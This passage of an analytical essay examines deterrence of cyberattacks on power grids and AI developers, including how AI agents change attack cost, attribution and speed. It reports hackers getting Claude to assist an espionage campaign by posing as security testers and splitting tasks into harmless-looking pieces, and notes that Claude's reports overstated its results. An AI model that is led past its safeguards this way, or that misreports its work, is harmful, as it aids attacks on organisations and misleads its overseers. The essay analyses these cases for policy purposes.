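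That partly supports the idea that vulnerable states show restraint. But vulnerability also led some teams to authorize junior commanders or automatic systems to launch nuclear weapons in case hackers cut off the leaders, which made an accidental war more likely. And 30% of all teams launched cyberattacks on civilian targets in the first scenario, even though both sides had nuclear weapons. The game doesn't show how many of those targets were power companies. Still, if real cabinets behaved this way, a crisis over Taiwan would put civilian infrastructure at considerable risk well before either side used nuclear weapons.

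Participants in other exercises have been more cautious. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey experiment with 800 people in which 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic measures, and 18% wanted to escalate. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano concluded from such simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way to avoid military force.

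The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that neither theory nor the available evidence justifies confidence that cyber operations calm a crisis, and that nobody has yet tried them in a crisis between two nuclear powers of similar strength. Its caution seems right, because wargame results depend heavily on the options that the designers offer. Players will often regard hacking as the gentler option if the alternative is bombing, but may not if the alternative is doing nothing.

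### Signals between governments

#### The Geneva meeting

According to unnamed people familiar with a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. This is the best evidence that China has told the United States what its access is for. The *Wall Street Journal* described the meeting in April 2025, and *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the main passages of that article.

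The *Journal*'s story began by saying that Chinese officials had "acknowledged" the attacks, but it also cited a former American official who called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the remarks surprised the Americans, who were used to denials.

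SecurityWeek adds that American officials concluded the intrusions were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan. If so, China was trying to deter the United States from defending Taiwan rather than from hacking Chinese power companies, and this kind of deterrence would not protect both countries' grids.

The timing also makes it hard to know what the hackers originally wanted. By December 2024, American agencies had been publishing details about Volt Typhoon for more than a year and a half, so China could hint at its involvement without revealing much. It may have turned an operation it had meant to keep secret into a threat.

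The remarks illustrate a problem that Schneider noted in 2018. War games had given no evidence that cyber operations were an effective signal, because connecting an operation with its effect was difficult and states could make threats without giving anything up. Even though the Chinese explained themselves in person in Geneva, the Americans still had to interpret what they meant.

#### American statements

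The United States has been vague about what it would do if someone attacked its infrastructure. Its 2015 military cyber strategy kept every option open without naming nuclear weapons, and the Obama administration promised "proportional" responses. The 2018 nuclear posture review went further by allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging attack. Kreps and Schneider, writing shortly before its publication, doubted such a threat would be credible because their survey suggested the public would consider nuclear retaliation excessive.

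American practice has been milder than these statements. In early 2018, Kreps and Schneider wrote that the United States had mostly answered cyberattacks with diplomatic, legal or economic measures, and that American decision-makers in crisis games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any size than to respond with military force. That record may not apply to a national blackout, since nobody had caused one. But a foreign government estimating r would have mostly mild responses as evidence.

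The Pentagon has also become less confident that hacking alone can deter adversaries. According to its 2023 cyber strategy, quoted by Booth and Reddie, cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation "render little deterrent effect on their own". If Chinese leaders believe that too, they will pay more attention to American aircraft carriers and sanctions than to American hackers in the networks of Chinese substations.

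### Did punishment change anyone's behaviour?

State hacking groups have often continued their operations after indictments and sanctions. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russians over Sandworm's attacks, but Sandworm tried twice to cut off power in Ukraine in 2022. In March 2022, prosecutors revealed charges against officers of the FSB's Centre 16, and less than four years later the same unit probably attacked Poland. In India, publicity about RedEcho in 2021 didn't prevent another campaign against grid centres the next year.

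More forceful measures don't have a clear record either. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, American military hackers disabled the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The Washington Post found no evidence that the operation had deterred Russia from later cyberattacks.

Governments take down networks mainly to remove the intruders' tools, so it would be unfair to judge these operations only by whether they deter attackers. The FBI's January 2024 operation against the routers Volt Typhoon was using forced the hackers to find new routers, but Dragos saw a related group inside American energy companies in 2025. It is too early to say what QTFY's hackers will do after the seizures of August 2026.

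None of this proves that punishment is useless. Without the indictments there might have been more attacks, and by 2022 Russian officers had much greater concerns than an American arrest warrant. Punishment may also have reduced commercial spying once. In September 2015, after the United States had charged five Chinese officers and threatened sanctions, President Xi promised that China wouldn't steal trade secrets for its companies. Security companies then saw fewer such intrusions for a while, though the decline seems to have begun before the promise.

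Lonergan (2025) concludes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in certain contexts. Most of the punishments described here were small and came long after the event, which is consistent with the difficulty of deterring hacking in general. A government that wants to prevent one particular act, such as a blackout during a crisis, can at least name that act in advance and threaten a larger punishment.

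### The same test for AI developers

The record for AI developers looks similar at first. As the deterrence argument predicts, foreign companies and hackers keep trying to copy their work, and nobody has publicly shown that a state has sabotaged a leading developer.

Accusations have had little visible effect on the copying of AI models through distillation. The White House accused Moonshot AI of distillation five months after Anthropic had publicly done the same. Since the accused are companies, threats aimed at the Chinese government may not reach the people who make the decisions. Lonergan makes the related point that, with military AI, a state may need to deter a private firm.

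The lack of known sabotage is even weaker evidence of deterrence for AI labs than for power grids. Leading AI models have been worth sabotaging for only a few years, and the public might never hear about a sabotaged training run. Chinese companies are also still learning from American models, so China currently gains more from copying American AI than it would from sabotaging it. That is enough to explain its restraint without any fear of retaliation.

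Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres fit the prediction that attacks mostly happen during wars, though they weren't cyberattacks and they hit general cloud facilities.

Like MAIM's critics, Lonergan doubts that states can draw a clear enough line to deter the development of a future AI system. She thinks it would be easier to deter particular uses of an existing one. But she concedes that threats to the electricity, data centres and chips that AI development needs might influence a rival's decisions. There is no publicly known case of such threats having this effect.

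If a state sabotaged a training run and the developer traced it, the response might be harsher than the record of mild responses suggests, even if nobody lost electricity. In Leal and Musgrave's survey, the amount of damage mattered more to respondents than whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the military. A ruined run could cost a developer billions of dollars, a loss respondents took about as seriously as several deaths.

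## AI-run intrusions and the choice between defence, retaliation and agreed limits

Most evidence on deterrence comes from operations that people ran by hand. Since 2025, hackers have been giving more of the work to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. Agents can affect deterrence without inventing new kinds of attack if they make existing kinds cheaper, faster or harder to trace.

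### What hackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company discovered in mid-September 2025. A group, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the operation into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, including exploring networks, finding and exploiting flaws, trying out stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

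Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, as many as four according to Mint. Claude's reports often overstated its results, for example by listing passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check them. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, so its account of their methods is good evidence. Its attribution of the attack is harder to check, because Anthropic relied on the hackers' servers and other clues that its report doesn't set out. The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

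In July 2026, hackers used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that they mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that agents had broken into government networks but reported no disruption.

The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. The number of successful attacks may have grown more slowly. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that reports of software flaws had reached record levels but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.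 Both observations may be correct, since TeamT5 was describing particular groups.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes the case closest to the power grid. On 19 August the agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written programs against Siemens PLCs (a common type of industrial controller) in the United States, and listed energy among the most targeted sectors. The programs could read and change a controller's memory, and the hackers disguised them as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies thought the hackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later, but didn't identify them or report any outage.

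In September 2026, Google had not yet seen hackers use a fully automatic system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), from the same site, reports that in November Google described a system that carried out an entire break-in without human approval. The system compared web software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and ran an attack. Its owner seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which are much easier targets than a control room. Google expects sophisticated attacks to become fully automatic within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

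Many hackers now use Artex, a free tool that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their own defences. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used it to breach American government agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the suspected breaches involving Artex were at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Hackers also entered an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information.

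The evidence for Chinese responsibility comes from unnamed American officials. An FBI alert about Artex, published in November, didn't mention these breaches. China's embassy denied the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. It is also unclear whether the hackers got anything sensitive.

### What AI changes for the attacker

The inequality used earlier compares an attacker's gain with its expected loss from retaliation. It leaves out the cost of carrying out the attack, which AI changes most directly. If C is that cost, a state attacks when

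G > C + a × r × L

#### Cost

In the earlier example, a blackout is worth 2 to the attacker but takes 3 units of effort, so the attacker has no reason to cause it. If AI agents reduce the effort to 1, the attack becomes worthwhile unless the expected loss from retaliation is more than 1. Retaliation then has to deter attacks that previously took too much effort to be worthwhile.

AI agents could save human hackers a lot of time. A hacker who needs ten minutes to review each agent's results can do 48 reviews in an eight-hour day. GovAI thought the main obstacle to a very large blackout was coordinating many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and agents could make that much easier. Anthropic has since written that the 2025 hackers used about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker, and that the automation set them apart.

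AI probably helps less in the second stage of an industrial attack, when hackers test their tools on real equipment. An agent can write a program for a controller, but it can't easily find out how a particular turbine will react. The August advisory says AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to build working tools, but the attacks it describes depend on known flaws, weak passwords and controllers exposed to the internet. AI therefore seems to help more with attacks like the one on Poland's wind farms than with causing a long regional blackout.

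#### The number of attackers

Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, said that AI gives mid-tier hackers "nation-state-type capabilities", according to GovCIO Media's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations*. He was arguing for the FBI to use more AI, but there are examples of what he describes. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with Artex, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Martin describes a group using Claude that found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the group's members were apparently undergraduates.

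Deterrence has to work on every group that could attack. Suppose each has a 1% chance of attacking a grid in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is about 5% with five such groups and about 39% with 50. Some of the new groups may also have no power grid, trade or territory that a government could threaten.

#### Attribution

Gompert and Saunders argued that a victim could narrow down the suspects because few actors could carry out a very large attack. That argument weakens as more groups acquire the ability. Shared tools also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often recognise hackers by their software. Amazon recorded Artex agents on decoy systems set up to attract hackers. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents belonged to various China-linked groups.

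Detection also depends on which model the hackers use. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign in its own records and closed the accounts. A group that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no such records with the developer. Lee adds that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their models. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, were the most common in the copies of Artex that hackers controlled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

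In the original example, AI would only have to reduce the chance of attribution from 0.9 to 0.45 for A to attack.

The effect is probably not large yet. Automated tools generate a lot of conspicuous activity, and their users are often careless. Researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet by early November, and the system that attacked French websites was discovered because its owner had left a server open. Investigators also use AI. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence from the 2025 campaign.

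#### Speed

Some Artex intrusions have gone from target selection to administrator-level access in under three hours, according to Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). In another case, criminals used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

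Punishment doesn't have to be as fast as the attack. Britain and the EU took more than six months to punish Russia with sanctions over Poland. Speed is a bigger problem for defenders, who may not have time to organise a response before the hackers have finished. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* points out that every security update now also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, so companies have less time to install it.

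Speed could also make pre-positioning less necessary. If agents could get into a rival's control systems within days, a government wouldn't need access in advance to answer a blackout in kind, and it wouldn't fear losing its means of retaliation whenever a utility changed its passwords. That would make a crisis somewhat calmer. But the three-hour figure is for administrator-level access, and taking control of a grid requires much more.

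Faster operations also leave people less time to catch mistakes. During the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes reported access it didn't have. An agent that instead underestimated its access might change settings on live equipment while its operators thought it was only gathering information. If this caused a blackout, the victim would have no reason to believe the operators when they called it an accident.

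#### How long access lasts

Volt Typhoon's hackers kept access for years by keeping their activity to a minimum. Today's automated tools, by contrast, "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words. A state can combine the two approaches. Anthropic found signs that the 2025 group used AI to break in and then passed lasting access to other teams.

AI may also help defenders find hidden intruders by detecting unusual behaviour. FBI officials told CyberScoop that faster discovery of flaws was already forcing organisations to update software more often, which closes some of the ways in. There seem to be no public figures on whether intruders now lose access sooner.

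Even a modest improvement in detection would matter. If a utility has a 2% chance of discovering an intruder each month, the intruder has about a 78% chance of going undetected for a year. If the monthly chance rises to 10%, that falls to about 28%. In the crisis example, if A expects any war to come in about a year, it would strike first once it put the chance of war above about 0.53, compared with 0.79 before. Better detection makes A's access less useful in the long run, but gives A more reason to use it early.

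### China's view of American models

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's critical infrastructure. He wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that they were a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find flaws and build malware. He said some countries and organisations could now find many flaws and link them into complete attacks automatically.

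Chen warned about what the two models could do, but didn't claim that anyone had used either against China. Western governments had given much the same warning in June. Martin notes that Chen didn't mention China's own use of AI in hacking. Leaked documents reported earlier in the year appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

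Chen had other reasons to sound worried, since the same article criticised American export controls and closed models and presented China as the open alternative. The article is still useful evidence about mutual vulnerability. The Chinese analysts whom Gompert and Saunders met before 2011 mostly seemed unaware of how exposed their country was, but China's top intelligence official now says publicly that the danger is serious. His government might respond by being more careful, improving its defences, or building up its ability to attack.

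### Three policies

Governments can respond to these changes by improving their defences, by promising to retaliate, or by agreeing on limits. Take the earlier case in which A thinks B is timid and expects to lose only 7.2 from an attack. With invented numbers, each policy could be enough to stop A:

| B's policy | What changes | A's gain | A's expected loss | B's own exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
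| None | Nothing | 10 | 7.2 | Unchanged |
| Defence and recovery | The blackout does half as much for A | 5 | 7.2 | Lower |
| Declared retaliation | The chance of retaliation rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 14.4 | Unchanged |
| Agreed limit | A also loses 4 in reputation if B identifies it | 10 | 10.8 | Unchanged |

Only defence makes B less vulnerable. A threat to retaliate leaves B just as exposed and can deter A only if A is vulnerable too. An agreement leaves both sides exposed but is meant to stop them from exploiting each other's vulnerabilities.

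#### Defence and faster recovery

American policy has been moving from preventing attacks towards recovering from them. In June 2026 the acting head of CISA said that major disruptions to critical infrastructure were inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). John Hultquist of Google similarly argued on the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat* that it is unrealistic to expect never to be hacked, and that the best protection is getting back to work quickly.

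Recovery has an advantage over the other policies when attackers use AI, because it works regardless of who the attackers are or how quickly they got in. Ukrainian crews and the staff at the smaller Polish heat plant got their equipment working again without knowing who had attacked it.

The smallest companies will find this hardest. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that a small utility defending itself against automated attacks "simply isn't a fair fight". John Watters of iCounter, another security firm, described a water utility where one person looks after everything from email to the industrial controllers. He wants the government to provide money and shared detection tools, because most such utilities will never build a security team. Both men work for security companies, but Littleton's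 experience supports them. CISA, which would presumably do much of this work, has lost many staff to job cuts.

Defending in a hurry can also cause harm. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, officials have warned that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI could add to technological outages. Under the August advisory, owners of industrial controllers should install security updates as soon as possible, but test them first on separate equipment, which a small utility may not have.

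#### A declared retaliation policy

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists, who put such a strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. The strategy would cover model weights and AI infrastructure but not power grids, though a similar policy could cover those.

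Under the strategy, a detailed and mostly secret document would guide officials on how to respond to different acts, with options including sanctions and diplomatic measures. A shorter public statement would warn other states without committing the government to an exact response. Gekker and colleagues think the United States currently risks retaliating without having warned anyone, which would bring the danger of escalation without the benefit of deterrence.

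They acknowledge that American agencies can usually identify the state behind a major operation but find it harder to prove this in public, so the strategy would have to settle in advance how to act when the accused state denies responsibility. They also acknowledge that naming particular AI assets as vital could show rivals what to attack, and that no government office is currently responsible for such a policy.

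A secret plan raises r only if rivals believe that it exists and that the president would follow it. President Trump responded to the reported breaches of American agencies by saying "We spy on China, they spy on us", and added that he thought the Americans did it better. States have usually treated espionage this way, and a foreign government would reasonably conclude that stealing secrets, perhaps including model weights, carries little risk. A threat to retaliate for sabotage would be easier to believe.

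American agencies are becoming more active without having declared which responses they would use. In August 2026 Trump authorised law enforcement agencies to work with private firms on cyber strikes against foreign hackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy, With Focus on Disrupting Threat Actors*. MeriTalk reported that the FBI also plans to use AI in offensive operations. This may make hacking harder, but a foreign government that finds an American company's agents in its networks could mistake them for the start of a military operation.

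#### Agreed limits

The main existing limit is the 2015 UN norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on it. In December 2015, the same month that Russian hackers cut off power in Ukraine, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

The norm is voluntary, and nobody enforces it. Governments can still cite it as an agreed standard when they accuse one another, which could add to an attacker's loss of reputation. Under another norm from the same report, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. That norm may become more important as AI lets private groups do what only states could do before. Neither norm clearly covers pre-positioning.

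China's embassy responded to the December accusations partly by calling for "new international rules" on AI and cybersecurity. China conceded nothing by making this call, because the embassy also denied the accusations. A proposed rule against pre-positioning in civilian power grids would better test whether China or the United States would accept limits, though neither could easily check that the other had complied.

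Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how a state can make a believable promise that it might later want to break. They take a harder case than power grids, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

One method is "tying hands", which means making a promise publicly so that breaking it damages the government's reputation. The damage has to outweigh what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise. Otherwise, such a government could make the promise and break it once it was strong enough. Patell and Guest think this is very hard to prevent when breaking the promise could bring lasting dominance over other countries. Causing a blackout would gain a government far less, so ordinary damage to its reputation might be enough to protect a promise about power grids, at least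 in peacetime. Patell and Guest also point out that governments change, so a rival that trusts one president may not trust the next.

A stronger method is to give up the ability to do harm. For power grids, a state would have to remove its hidden access to its rival's systems, but it can't prove that it has none left. If it shows the rival one way in and closes it, the rival will still wonder whether there are others.

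Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance can work, because it only has to keep a rival from thinking that war is the better choice. In the crisis example, where the threshold for striking first is 0.62, a promise that lowers A's estimate of the chance of war from 0.65 to 0.6 would be enough, even if A only half believes it. They also cite the Cold War, when the United States sometimes put stability ahead of the ability to win when designing its nuclear forces.

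### Could better defence make war more likely?

These policies can conflict. If both states hold back because they fear for their own power supplies, a state that improves its defences has less reason to hold back. Suppose both states are in A's position in the original example, so each expects to gain 10 by attacking and lose 18 to retaliation. If B then improves its defences enough to halve the harm from retaliation, its expected loss falls to 9, which is less than its gain, so it has a reason to attack A.

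A can anticipate this and might seek more access to B's grid, threaten something else that B values, or act before B finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, expresses a similar worry when it asks states not to protect their AI projects too heavily.

But better defence also removes much of the reward for striking first, so an attacker has less reason to hurry. In the crisis example, if B's defences reduce A's gain from 10 to 5, the threshold for striking first rises from 0.62 to 13 ÷ 15.5, or about 0.84. Even if B also becomes better at finding intruders, so that the chance of A's access surviving until the war falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold is still about 0.76.

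The reply works once the defences are in place. While B is still building them, A can gain 10 by attacking now but only 5 by attacking later. The threshold then falls to 8 ÷ 15.5, or about 0.52, which is lower than if B had done nothing. The danger is therefore greatest after A notices B's new defences and before B completes them. If B also hunts for intruders during that period, so that A's chance of keeping its access drops to 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.47.

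AI could shorten that period by helping B find and fix flaws faster, but it could also help A exploit its remaining access before losing it. B can reduce the danger by improving its defences in peacetime, when A puts the chance of war well below any of these thresholds, and by encouraging A to improve its own defences too. If both grids become harder to damage at about the same time, neither state gains much freedom to attack the other.

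Even if B finishes first, spare transformers in its warehouses won't protect it from missiles or sanctions.
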